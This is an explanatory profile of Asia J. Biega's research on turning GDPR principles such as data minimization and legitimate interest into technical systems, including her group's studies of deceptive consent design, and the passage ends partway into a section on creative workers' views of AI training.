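# Asia J. Biega on responsible computing, accountability and turning law into technical systems

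## Biega's research program and the public record of her views

Asia J. Biega is a computer scientist who heads the Responsible Computing research group at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy (MPI-SP) in Bochum, Germany. Responsible computing is the design and study of computing systems so that they respect legal, ethical and social constraints. Most of her work is on information access systems, such as search engines and recommenders, which select what people see from a large collection. Much of it concerns operationalization, which means turning an abstract rule or concept into something a system can compute, measure or enforce. In *From regulations to implementations*, the abstract of a 2025 keynote, Biega writes that the number of regulations keeps growing while their implementation in information access systems "often falls short".

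### From search engines to data protection

Biega did her doctoral research at the Max Planck Institutes for Informatics and for Software Systems, under Gerhard Weikum and Krishna Gummadi. She submitted her thesis to Saarland University in December 2018 under the name Joanna Biega, which also appears on her early papers.

Biega's research starts from the idea that a search engine affects two groups of people, whom Biega (2018), in *Enhancing Privacy and Fairness in Search Systems*, calls searchers and search subjects. Searchers type the queries, and search subjects are the people the engine ranks, either directly, as on a recruiting site, or indirectly, as when Airbnb ranks apartments and thereby their hosts. Subjects receive exposure, the share of users' attention that comes with their positions in the rankings, but they do not always want it. A job candidate hopes recruiters will find her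 profile, but few people want their old posts to come up when a stranger searches for a disease.

The thesis contains four models, each of which gives a loose concern a form that a computer can work with:

- For fairness, Biega proposed that subjects should receive exposure in proportion to their relevance. A single ranking cannot achieve this, since only one result can come first, so the model spreads exposure over a series of rankings while limiting the loss in their quality.
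- For unwanted exposure, she proposed showing people the sensitive queries that bring up their profile among the top results. The method runs search backwards, from a profile to the queries that lead to it, and then orders those queries by how sensitive they are.
- For privacy risk in online communities, she scored users by how closely their writing matches sensitive topics, with crowd workers supplying the sensitivity ratings. She then checked the scores against people's own perceptions of risk.
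- For personalized search, she proposed splitting up the search histories of different users and merging the pieces into synthetic profiles. Each piece stays coherent enough to be useful for personalization, but no profile should look much like a real person's.

Biega based the case for these models on users' rights and the harms that search systems can do to users, rather than starting from a statute. But the method carries over easily to law. A researcher chooses a value, defines a measurable proxy for it, and then finds out what the system loses when that value is respected.

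Biega worked on privacy infrastructure at Google, according to her later biographies. Her thesis acknowledgments show that this was an internship with a team in Zurich during her doctorate. After her doctorate, she took a postdoctoral position at Microsoft Research Montréal, where her group, FATE, worked on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. She also advised Microsoft product teams on those issues and on privacy. By early 2021 she was at MPI-SP and hiring.

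### What the group studies

On her website, Biega describes the group's subject as "online socio-technical systems", which she says include algorithms, people, legal regulations, interfaces and data. Under this description, any of these parts can be a cause when something goes wrong. Suppose a website asks for consent to track its visitors and nearly all of them agree. An engineer who looks only at the code will find that it records each choice correctly. Someone who also studies the interface may find that the "accept" button is large and refusing takes four clicks, and someone who studies the visitors may find that few of them read the text. Whether the consent is valid depends on all of this and on the law.

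The description then names three topics of current work. The first is to operationalize concepts from data protection law, such as data minimization, fairness, privacy, accountability and transparency. The second is to model human biases in information access and social computing systems, where rankings shape what people click and those clicks shape later rankings. The third is to develop ways to measure how these systems affect users' behavior, beliefs, cognition and well-being.

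Outside accountability depends most on the third topic. To hold a platform responsible for a harm, a regulator needs to show that the harm exists and how large it is, and a drop in well-being is much harder to measure than a password leak.

### The law behind the research

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identifiable person, so search queries, clicks and film ratings fall under it once they are tied to an account. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a guide for lawyers and academics, the GDPR tries to answer questions about information in advance, so handling personal data always takes careful planning.

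Under the principle of purpose limitation, a streaming service that recommends films must specify why it collects viewing histories, and it may not later use them in ways incompatible with that purpose. If it collected them to recommend films, it would have trouble defending their sale to an insurer. Under the principle of data minimization, the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. The company should therefore ask whether it needs ten years of viewing history to make good recommendations, or whether six months would do. It can answer only if it has stated the purpose with some precision, which is why the two principles depend on each other.

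The company also needs a legal basis, one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows anyone to process personal data. The best known is consent, which must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and which people may withdraw. Others include the performance of a contract and compliance with a legal obligation. Legitimate interest is the most flexible and doesn't require consent. The company must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The company makes this assessment first, though people can object and regulators can disagree. The two principles still apply whichever basis the company chooses, so even a viewer who clicks "accept" has not agreed to unlimited collection.

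Some of these rules may soon change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, companies could rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI systems, subject to conditions. The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would fall outside it for any company that has no means of identifying the people. The member states agreed on their own negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported that they want to keep the existing definition and make AI training easier. People who build legal requirements into software therefore can't yet be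 sure whether the law will still require them to treat coded records as personal data in a few years.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, sets duties for online services that carry other people's content, whereas the GDPR protects people with respect to data about them. The heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that their services create, meaning society-wide harms such as the spread of illegal content or negative effects on elections, fundamental rights, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce these risks, pay for independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that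 does not rely on profiling the user.

Systemic risks are harder to operationalize than data minimization. One can at least count the records a company holds about a viewer, but "negative effects on civic discourse" have no agreed unit of measurement and no obvious point at which a company has reduced them enough.

### From GDPR concepts to AI governance

Biega's descriptions of her own work have shifted over about five years. The group description dates from early 2021, and the only law it names is the GDPR. *Data Considerations for Responsible Data-Driven Systems* (Biega, 2022), the abstract and biography for a talk in Dortmund, replaces data protection law with the broader principles of responsible computing, data governance and ethics, and digital well-being. She still describes the task as "computationally operationalizing" those principles. The same wording appears in *Women in IT Security*,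 a profile by CASA, the computer security research cluster in Bochum where she is a principal investigator.

Biega's biography for the 2025 keynote listed her focus as technology governance and regulation, social responsibility, and digital well-being, and no longer used the word "operationalizing". The keynote abstract mentions protecting user data, the rights of people whose work goes into training data, and protecting society from systemic risks. On 16 January 2026, a call for a PhD student named two topics: AI governance and regulation "through computational and socio-technical lens", and approaches to digital well-being. A copy survives on Lightnews, which collects posts from the social network Bluesky. The copy names no author, but it directs applicants to Biega's website, so she very probably wrote it.

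Part of this change is only in the labels. The 2021 description already included well-being and the aim of mitigating "systemic and individual harms", when the DSA was still a proposal. Biographies are also tailored to their hosts, and the 2025 one accompanied a talk on recommenders in the public interest. She has not dropped data protection either. *Data Protection in Data-Driven Systems*, a talk abstract from Max Planck Law, again covers purpose limitation, data minimization, consent and legitimate interest. The abstract is undated, but its biography lists her role at a 2025 conference as already complete.

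Biega is probably still asking the same question, how legal requirements fare inside real systems, but about a wider range of rules. Between 2021 and 2025 the EU adopted both the DSA and the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence, which added far more requirements to study. The role of computation did change, since in 2021 the group promised "computational interpretations of legal requirements", while the later texts give more room to governance, including the organizations that have to carry out the requirements.

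### Roles outside the laboratory

Biega was one of three general co-chairs of the 2025 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main academic conference on the social effects of computing. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) announced 217 peer-reviewed papers from computing, law, the social sciences and the humanities, and more than 500 expected participants. The role fits her view that computer scientists cannot settle questions about these effects on their own, but it does not show that she agrees with any particular paper on the program. The sponsors included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, several of which run services that the DSA regulates most heavily.

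Earlier, she helped organize a plenary discussion at the 2020 conference about when not to design, build or deploy a technology. Her involvement suggests that she does not think every legal or ethical problem can be solved with a better algorithm.

She has also served as an external expert for the European Commission. Her biography on the website of CPDP, a European conference on data protection, and her later biographies mention this work but don't give its subject, date or outcome. They therefore don't show what she advised or whether any rule reflects her advice.

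### Where her views are on record

Biega has published many technical papers but few long statements of opinion, so the type of source limits which views a reader can attribute to her.

Biega's talk abstracts are in her own voice, but they usually introduce an argument without making it. In her abstract for Max Planck Law, she writes that practical implementations of data protection principles "leave much to be desired" and promises to explore the computational and human factors responsible, but she does not rank them there. In the summary of *Between computation and regulation* (Biega, 2024), a report she wrote alone for her institute, she similarly calls it challenging to bridge technological and legal realities and expects foundational and interdisciplinary research to help.

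In *Interview Of The Week*, Schenker questioned Biega for *The Innovator*, a business publication, about how companies should approach ethics and privacy. The full interview is available only to subscribers, but in the one public quotation Biega says of consumers, "It is in your company's interest to do a better job protecting them." She is appealing to executives' self-interest, but that doesn't mean she expects self-interest to be enough, since in the keynote abstract she counts policies and regulations among the pillars of responsible computing. The Offspring Podcast's *Data Minimization, Privacy, and Responsible Computing* discusses similar topics, including why companies collect more data than they need, but its written summary is the producers' paraphrase. The transcript of another podcast, *Consequential*, provides a longer record of her own words.

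The research papers contain the most detailed arguments, and nearly all of them have several authors. The 2020 paper on data minimization has five, including the legal scholar Michèle Finck, so its statements about what the GDPR requires are the joint position of all five. Biega is the sole author of her thesis, but it also draws on shared work. She had published its model of fair exposure with Gummadi and Weikum earlier in 2018.

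## Turning a legal principle into a computation

Data minimization is the legal principle Biega has done the most to turn into code. Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary", but a program cannot apply those words directly to a film rating. Someone first has to choose a purpose, a measure of how well the system serves it, a rule for dropping data, and a limit on how much worse the service may get, and for whom.

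### From the wording to a definition

In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) split the principle into three requirements. Relevance rules out data with no bearing on the purpose. They note that a shop asking for your date of birth to recommend products would fail this requirement, unless its recommendations were based on astrology. Adequacy can require more data, for example when a model works badly for a group that is rare in the dataset. Necessity can only limit how much data a company uses. If the company could get similarly good results from less personal data, it probably does not need the rest.

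The study turns only necessity into a computation, which requires specifying the purpose the data is necessary for. A recommender can run without personal data by suggesting the same popular films to everyone, so a company collects ratings to improve its service rather than to provide it. But "improving user experience" is generally too vague to count as a purpose under the GDPR. The study therefore ties the purpose to a performance metric and counts data as necessary if the metric gets worse without it.

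They then defined two versions of the rule. In both, the system keeps the same number of ratings, k, for every user, and k should be as small as possible. Under global data minimization, the average loss in quality across all users must stay below a threshold, λ. Under per-user data minimization, each user's loss must stay below λ. Suppose λ is 0.05 and a service has two users, one who loses nothing and one who loses 0.08. The average loss is 0.04, so the service satisfies the global version but not the per-user one.

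### What happened when the researchers withheld data

The main experiment used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The researchers sampled about 2,500 users with at least 45 ratings each, and checked the results on a second dataset of Google ratings for places. For 70% of the users, the algorithm had every rating. For the other 30%, the researchers set aside some of each user's ratings for testing and gave the algorithm only 1, 3, 7, 15 or at most 100 of the rest.

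They compared two standard algorithms. The nearest-neighbor method predicts your rating of a film from the ratings of up to 30 people with similar tastes. The other, SVD, learns 30 numbers for each user and each film and predicts a rating from how well the two sets match. They tested seven strategies for choosing which ratings to keep. The table gives the average prediction error (root mean squared error, so lower is better) for ratings from 0.5 to 5 stars.

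| Ratings the algorithm saw | Nearest neighbors | SVD |
|---|---|---|
| All available | 0.915 | 0.818 |
| 7 at random | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 7 most recent | 1.028 | 0.851 |
| 7 the user liked most | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| 7 the user liked least | 1.039 | 1.015 |
| 7 for the most-rated films | 0.966 | 0.849 |
| 7 for the most typical films | 1.073 | 0.847 |
| 7 for films with the most varied ratings | 1.020 | 0.842 |

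Keeping only seven of a user's ratings meant withholding 90% of their data on average. When those seven were chosen at random, SVD's error rose by only 0.025, while the nearest-neighbor method's rose by about four times as much. Which ratings were kept could matter more than how many. SVD had a higher error with a user's 15 favorites (0.999) than with a single random rating (0.876), probably because favorites alone give a lopsided picture of someone's taste.

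These losses are easy to underestimate because 61% of the ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4, so even a crude guess would be fairly close. The system also had full data on most users, which makes it easier to serve one more person who reveals little. The experiment is good evidence that a newcomer to a large service can often share much less, but much weaker evidence about whether the whole service could run on a tenth of its data.

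Some individuals also had substantial losses that didn't show in the averages. Biega and colleagues used six characteristics, including the number of ratings and the variety of genres in a profile, to try to predict who would lose. For nearest neighbors, these explained at most about 10% of the variation in losses. For SVD they explained up to 40%, but only when the system kept favorites or least favorites. A company would therefore struggle to predict which customers minimization would hurt.

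The paper's conclusion that minimization harms underserved users most is doubtful. It rests on the finding that people whose predictions were most accurate with full data tended to lose the most. But accurate predictions mean that the system was serving those people well, so the finding suggests the opposite. The authors' separate worry about minorities is more plausible, although they did not test it. A few ratings are enough to identify mainstream tastes, but someone with unusual tastes may have to reveal more to get predictions of the same quality.

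For any given threshold, the per-user rule allows less deletion than the global one. The paper leaves open which rule the law requires. The GDPR calls for each processing operation to be examined individually, but some of its duties, such as data protection by design, make more sense when applied to a whole system.

### When to stop collecting

A practical problem with this approach is that only a company that already holds the full history can measure what it would lose by deleting part of it. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2022), which Biega and Finck also co-wrote, moves the decision to the time of collection. Its method, FIDO (Framework for Inhibiting Data Overcollection), uses a learning curve, which plots a model's error against the amount of training data. The error starts high, falls steadily, and then levels off.

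FIDO collects data in batches. After each batch, it trains the model on samples of different sizes, measures the error on ratings set aside for testing, and fits a curve to the results. It uses the slope of the curve to estimate how much one more rating would reduce the error, and stops collecting data once that estimate falls below a threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that the error after n records is 0.10 + 1/√n, where more data cannot reduce the 0.10. One more record then cuts the error by about 1/(2n^1.5). If the company stops when that gain drops below 0.00001, it stops after about 1,357 records, with an error of about 0.127. The GDPR does not specify the threshold, and with one ten times smaller the company would stop after about 6,300 records, with an error of about 0.113.

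Real curves are less regular, so FIDO fits a separate formula to each of the three phases. On the larger Google dataset, at one of the thresholds, someone who knew the true curve would have stopped after collecting 41% of the available ratings. FIDO stopped at 42%. The conventional method of fitting a single formula put the stopping point at 61%, so a company using it in good faith would have collected about 50% more data than it needed. The threshold mattered here too, since making it ten times stricter on the larger MovieLens sample moved the correct stopping point from 13% of the data to 53%.

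As in the 2020 study, results for individual users differed from the average. For roughly 20% of users, the recommendations got worse as the system collected more data, though each user had few test ratings and the measurements were noisy. Shanmugam and colleagues also tried algorithms that ask for the most informative ratings first. These algorithms took a large share of the data from a few people, and the researchers recommend random collection instead.

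### Can the principles coexist with big data?

*Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) sets out, and then replies to, the argument of several scholars that these two principles were already obsolete. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova held that big data is valuable only if companies gather as much data as possible and keep reusing it for new purposes. Moerel and Prins wrote that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned". The argument has some merit, because data is often valuable for answering questions nobody had thought of when it was collected. For example, recordings from voice-operated devices can later help to train algorithms that predict a speaker's health.

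In studies of search, machine translation, image recognition and recommendation, each additional batch of data tends to help less than the one before, so many systems could work with much less data than they use. Removing noisy or irrelevant data can even improve a model.

The other part is the legal point that purpose limitation leaves more room for personalization than its critics suggest. A streaming company that states its purpose as "improving user experience" would fail the test, but one that writes "provide personalized video recommendations" would very likely pass. Biega and Finck call this largely an exercise in "skilled legal drafting". They mention a Belgian school that broke the rule by emailing parents with all the addresses visible, because informing parents did not require sharing the addresses. They ask whether the school would have complied if it had listed networking between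 parents as a second purpose.

The ban on incompatible reuse is stricter. A shop that collects an address for billing cannot use it to recommend products by location. Biega and Finck suggest that compatibility could be tested computationally by checking whether the metrics for the two purposes rise together. If ratings of hiking gear also improve recommendations of hiking clothes, the second use is arguably compatible with the first. They acknowledge that the correlation could be spurious.

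Profiling and automated decisions raise further problems. The GDPR lets a company reuse data for statistics, such as a forecast of how many customers will leave, but not to predict whether a particular customer will leave and then offer her a better deal. Minimization can also conflict with fairness, because a company with no data on gender will struggle to check whether its model treats men and women differently. The GDPR ranks neither principle above the other. When people withdraw consent, removing their data from a trained model may mean retraining it from scratch.

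Biega and Finck conclude that the principles are feasible but challenging. The main obstacles they see are the difficulty of measuring legal concepts, conflicts between principles, the resources needed to remove data from models, and weak enforcement, rather than the quantity of data. Their conclusion is a good answer to the claim that personalization cannot work under the GDPR, though purpose limitation is workable in their account partly because it restricts so little. It does not refute the claim that unforeseen reuse of data has value, and no experiment on film ratings could. *The European Union general data protection regulation* treats that question as political, because the EU knew the objection and chose privacy and data protection anyway.

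### Working with lawyers

Finck co-wrote all three papers, and their legal analysis shapes the computation. Because the law rejects vague purposes, the 2020 paper uses metrics. Its experiment then raised the legal question of whether a company may protect its users on average or must protect each of them.

Exchange between law and computer science is the core of Biega's case for interdisciplinary work. Biega and Finck argue that computer scientists need measurable definitions, while legislators keep principles general so that they fit many situations. They suggest that regulators could issue more specific guidance for a company's lawyers and engineers to make concrete, and that researchers could propose technical definitions for legal experts to evaluate. They are not sure that compliance should be fully automated, since it often depends on context and may take too many resources to measure.

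Biega and Finck (2022) took the same approach to teaching in *Translation/Dialogue Tutorial*, a 90-minute session planned for the FAccT conference. It drew on legal and computing research, guidelines from data protection authorities and court rulings. The plan allowed 20 minutes for each principle, covering its legal components, what platforms do in practice, and recent attempts to compute it, plus 10 minutes for trade-offs and 15 for questions.

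Biega also appeared on the Offspring Podcast, from the Max Planck doctoral researchers' network PhDnet, where she discussed the importance of interdisciplinary work and compared her time at Google and Microsoft with academia. The episode's written description does not give her reasons for valuing interdisciplinary work, so the papers are a better guide to them.

### Who decides what is necessary?

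The most serious weakness of performance-based minimization is that the company chooses the purpose, the metric and the model. Biega and Finck recognized this. A company could pick an algorithm that needs a lot of data and then use that need to justify collecting it. It could also request a large dataset in which every item seems to matter, even though a different, smaller one would work about as well.

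Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, measured how much such choices matter. The 2020 study kept the same number of ratings for everyone. Because people differ in how much data they need, Leysen and colleagues first changed the definition, searching for the smallest history that preserved a given share of each user's own recommendation quality. They tested two models on data from Netflix, MovieLens and a music service.

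On MovieLens, a simple model called ItemKNN could keep 98% of its quality with 15.5% of the data, but needed 99.9% of the data to keep its full quality. EASE, the more accurate of the two models on Netflix, needed 60.8% of the MovieLens data even at the 98% level. The same viewing history can therefore be mostly superfluous or almost entirely necessary, depending on a setting the law does not mention. Leysen and colleagues call these choices "arguably arbitrary" and doubt that a universal standard is practical. A regulator using this method would have to set the metric and the acceptable loss, or at least make companies justify theirs.

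Accuracy alone probably can't determine which data are "necessary" either. Metrics are proxies, as when a company counts clicks to estimate satisfaction, and a good recommender should also offer variety and some surprises. Users also have their own purposes. Biega and Finck give the example of someone who rates films to keep a record of what she has watched. An algorithm that deleted her old ratings because they no longer improved the predictions would destroy that record. A test based only on performance also ignores how sensitive the data are, so it would keep a highly sensitive detail for a tiny gain in accuracy.

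### Less data does not guarantee privacy

The 2020 paper did not present minimization as a definition of privacy, and its results support that choice. When profiles held up to 100 ratings, an attacker needed to know an average of 1.55 of them to single someone out. Reducing each profile to seven random ratings raised that average only to 1.89, while keeping ratings of the most popular films instead raised it to 2.33.

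Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, tested this with simulated attacks. They could discard more than 80% of the entries in a bank's marketing data and lose only 2% in accuracy. But on a dataset of handwritten digits, removing about 80% of the data with most of their algorithms barely reduced the risk of re-identification, and an attacker could still match nearly every record to its original. The test assumed a strong attacker, who already had the complete originals and only needed to find which record was whose.

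They also ran one algorithm five times on the bank data, changing only the random settings. No two of the resulting datasets overlapped by more than about 26%. No single set was "necessary", and the different sets may carry different privacy risks.

In *SoK*, a review of the field, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) call the number of features a naive measure of privacy risk, because an attacker can often infer a missing feature from the others. They suggest measuring how well attacks succeed, for example at reconstructing deleted values or linking records to other sources. Where an attacker gets in also matters, because deleting data on a company's servers doesn't protect it from someone who intercepts it on the way there.

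Recent work addresses this problem by putting privacy directly into the calculation. When Ganesh and colleagues made their algorithm prioritize deleting the most identifying features, the risk of re-identification fell by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) applies a similar idea to software that looks for unusual events in video, and scores each setting on both detection and privacy leakage. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that operate a computer by reading its screen. The program runs on the user's device and gives each item on the screen separate scores for sensitivity and for how much the task needs it. It then passes the item on, replaces it with something vaguer or removes it.

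Language models make it harder to say in advance what data a task needs. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) searches for the least revealing version of a prompt that still gets a good answer. GPT-5 still gave good answers at a redaction rate of 85.7%. But when the researchers asked models to predict what information they needed, the models tended to overshare, making details vaguer when they could have removed them. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) identifies the same difficulty for agents, since a request in ordinary language does not specify which data it requires. The paper also points to an obstacle that no algorithm removes: companies routinely get users to click "accept", and in practice that click overrides the duty to minimize data.

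## Why legal rules fall short in deployed systems

In the abstract of her keynote at FAccTRec 2025, a workshop on responsible recommender systems, Biega attributes the gap between regulations and real information access systems to "computational and organizational factors". Computational factors would include the difficulty of choosing a metric and a threshold for data minimization. Organizational factors would include who makes that choice, how much they know about the law, and what the company earns from the data it keeps.

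In the abstract she wrote for Max Planck Law and reused for an online RAISE talk, *Toward Effective Data Governance in Data-Driven Systems*, she blames "computational and human factors" instead. "Human" suggests individuals, such as a visitor who clicks "accept" without reading or a developer who misreads a rule, while "organizational" suggests budgets, job descriptions and business models. The difference is weak evidence that she changed her mind, because she defines neither term and the talks are undated.

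More detailed evidence comes from four studies led by Lin Kyi, a doctoral student at MPI-SP, with Biega as last author. The studies point to unclear rules, misleading interfaces, shared industry templates and company incentives as causes, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Developers without lawyers

In *Turning to Online Forums for Legal Information*, Kyi, Santos and colleagues (2025) collected 319 posts from Law Stack Exchange, Reddit and Stack Overflow about legitimate interest, a legal basis that does not require consent. About half the posts asked technical questions, and the researchers assumed developers had written those. Marketers and business owners also posted.

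Many posters didn't know which legal basis to choose, or who in their company was responsible for choosing it. They often assumed that the developer was the data protection officer by default, and one explained that the company couldn't afford a lawyer. Others were unsure whether they were responsible for data that outside services collected through their site. Developers sometimes are responsible for this. The researchers describe one who had to pay a fine because a WordPress site used Google Fonts, which a German court considered non-compliant.

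The researchers checked 94 accepted answers on Law Stack Exchange and found that they tended to be legally sound, though sometimes incomplete. So the rule can be understood, but it is hard to apply without help. People who understand a rule rarely post questions about it, and companies with legal departments presumably don't post on Reddit, so the study can't be used to estimate how common the confusion is.

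Confusion is also only a partial explanation, because some posters understood the rule well enough to look for a way around it. They wondered whether they could ask for consent and then rely on legitimate interest for anyone who refused.

### What the privacy notices looked like

When a company relies on legitimate interest, a person's main protection is the right to object, which is only useful if people can find it. Kyi, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023) examined how websites present it in *Investigating Deceptive Design in GDPR's Legitimate Interest*. In May 2022 they crawled 10,000 of the world's most popular sites from a French internet address. They searched the first two layers of each privacy notice (the cookie banner) for the phrase "legitimate interest" and flagged 643 sites. They then removed notices in other languages, sites that had changed, and pages with the phrase only in their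 code, which left 474 sites.

| What the notice did | Sites | Share of 474 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned that users can object | 473 | 99.8% |
| Gave users a way to object | 464 | 97.9% |
| Listed the purposes that rely on legitimate interest | 409 | 86.3% |
| Mentioned legitimate interest only after a click | 201 | 42.4% |
| Had switches for both consent and legitimate interest | 147 | 31.0% |

Nearly all of these sites respected the right to object on paper, but many had no button for objecting to everything at once. Users often had to go through the purposes or advertising partners one by one and turn off options that the site had turned on by default. Few people will do this. Kyi and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 1.3% of interactions with privacy notices involved adjusting such settings.

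The double switches are the most legally doubtful feature, because each purpose can have only one legal basis. A visitor who switches off "consent" for personalized ads may think she has refused them, even though the "legitimate interest" switch beside it stays on.

The researchers sorted what they found into six deceptive designs, meaning interfaces that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make:

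- "Maximize" means collecting more data than the task needs, for example through options that are on by default.
- "Centralize" means that the same few companies gather data from visitors across many websites.
- "Obscure" means making it hard to learn how a company uses the data.
- A "roach motel" is easy to enter and hard to leave. Accepting everything takes one click, and objecting takes many.
- "Complex choice architecture" covers the double switches and the long lists of partners.
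- "Vague terminology" covers explanations that explain nothing. One notice answered the question of how legitimate interest works by stating that some vendors use personal data on the basis of their legitimate interest.

"Centralize" fits the definition poorly, since it describes where the data goes and steers nobody. The other five are well supported.

The researchers also suspect that many more sites use legitimate interest without disclosing it, because only 4.74% of the 10,000 mentioned it. They may be right, but the crawler searched for an English phrase and many popular sites aren't in English, so the figure is weak evidence of how many sites fail to disclose it. They add that the designs "may be intentional", since more data brings in more revenue, but accept that they cannot establish intent. A site owner could also get the same interface by installing someone else's template.

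### One framework behind every notice

All 474 sites used the Transparency and Consent Framework, a standard from IAB Europe, the online advertising trade association. The framework supplies a list of purposes, and firms called consent management platforms build it into the ready-made notices they sell. Several of its advertising purposes relied on legitimate interest, although Kyi and colleagues argue that advertising requires consent. When a notice explained whose interests were at stake, they were almost always those of advertisers and other outside companies.

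In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority found that the framework breached the GDPR. Three months later, all 474 sites in the sample were still using it, and in September the dispute went to the EU's Court of Justice. This is strong evidence that industry standards matter, because thousands of websites had in effect let one trade association interpret the law for them. The evidence is a little weaker than the figure suggests, because the framework itself uses the term "legitimate interest" and the crawler would have missed a site that described the same practice in other words. The figures also describe the framework as it stood in May 2022.

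The researchers want authorities to monitor the consent platforms closely because a shared template can spread improvements as easily as mistakes. They also recommend fewer choices, neutral language and a single button for objecting to everything.

### What users make of it

In the second half of the study, Kyi and colleagues surveyed 400 people living in the EU and analyzed 399 responses. Each participant imagined using one of eight kinds of website, such as a bank or a news site, and rated how comfortable they were with the site using their data without permission for various purposes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the two most acceptable purposes averaged barely above the midpoint, with security and debugging at 3.17 and detecting fraud and helping law enforcement at 3.03. Analytics averaged 2.42, personalized content 2.07 and personalized ads 1.80.

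Participants were more comfortable with a purpose if they thought it benefited themselves, other users or society, and less comfortable if they thought it benefited the company or its partners. Age, gender and knowledge of privacy settings made no significant difference in that analysis. In separate tests, however, younger people were slightly more comfortable with several purposes. About three quarters of the participants were under 35, so the general public may be even less comfortable with these practices.

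Most participants understood the double switches, but when shown the possible settings, 119 of the 399 did not pick out "legitimate interest only" as one under which the site would collect their data. Those people could have refused consent and wrongly believed that they had stopped the data collection.

The article won the 2024 Stefano Rodotà Data Protection Award in its category. The Council of Europe jury named Kyi as the winner and listed Biega among five co-authors, so the prize mentioned in Biega's biographies was shared.

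*It doesn't tell me anything about how my data is used* (Kyi, Mhaidli and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 23 people in the UK and Ireland about six purposes that privacy notices commonly give for using data. None of them felt well informed about what happens to their data online. Asked about "strictly necessary" cookies, one replied, "Necessary for who?" Almost all of them confused "advertising" with "personalized advertising", and many believed that every purpose was secretly about ads.

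The title quotes a participant's complaint about "personalized content", a purpose much like the one that Biega and Finck expected to pass the legal test. A purpose can pass that test without telling users which data the company takes, how long it keeps the data or who else receives it.

Participants also wanted links to further details but admitted that they probably wouldn't read them. Most preferred descriptions that reassured them their data would be safe, yet the legitimate interest study had criticized notices for stressing the benefits of sharing data. A notice designed to please users could easily become more effective at getting them to agree.

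### Does protecting users pay?

Biega told Schenker that consumers are "becoming increasingly aware" of privacy, security and ethics, and that protecting consumers better would serve companies' own interests. This depends on unhappy consumers doing something that costs the company money. Interviews by Kyi and colleagues suggest that they mostly don't. Almost all participants did whatever made the notice disappear, and some felt resigned because organizations "have more power in the end".

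Data also brings in money right away. One forum poster, whose company's app depended on ads, worried about losing revenue because some users refused consent. The legitimate interest study, which Biega co-wrote, likewise attributes deceptive design to the revenue that extra data brings. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies already benefit from restraint.

None of these studies measured profits or lost customers, so they can't disprove her claim. It is probably truer of a bank, which depends on trust, than of a free website funded by advertising. It works better as advice to executives than as a description of the market, and would become more accurate if violations regularly led to large fines.

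### Few cases and hurried assessments

For *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine practitioners who work in or alongside EU regulatory bodies about software that detects deceptive design automatically. Their findings suggest that large numbers of fines are unlikely. Researchers have built many such tools, usually to sort interfaces into categories, whereas regulators need evidence that an interface breaks a particular legal provision and must be able to account for how they obtained it. Regulators can also pursue only a few cases from across the whole internet, so flagging thousands more doesn't remove the bottleneck.

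By that standard, the 2022 crawl is only partly useful to a regulator. The double switches conflict with a definite rule, but "complex choice architecture" is not an offense. The practitioners saw more promise in tools that collect evidence in a traceable way or reveal deceptive behavior that isn't visible on screen.

If regulators can check only a few companies, compliance at the rest depends largely on how they check themselves. The GDPR requires an impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries. They found that organizations often improvised these assessments without an established method and rarely considered trade-offs between different protection goals. Participants also felt that the process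 neglected the interests of the people whose data was processed. Some worried about "assessment fatigue" because the AI Act adds a fundamental rights assessment for certain systems.

This matters for legitimate interest, where a company must weigh its own interests against those of the same people. If professionals think even formal assessments neglect these people, companies probably don't do much better when weighing their interests. Both studies are small and recruited participants partly through the researchers' own contacts, so they can show what kinds of problems occur but not how common they are. Still, they support Biega's point about organizational factors, and they come from outside her group.

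### Consent, credit and compensation for creative work

Consent has also become a central demand of artists and writers whose work companies use to train generative AI. They often combine it with credit and compensation as the "3 Cs", a phrase Monica Boța-Moisin coined in 2017 in a campaign to protect the cultural property of Indigenous people. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) asked 20 creative professionals (seven artists or designers, six writers and seven programmers) what they thought of the 3 Cs.

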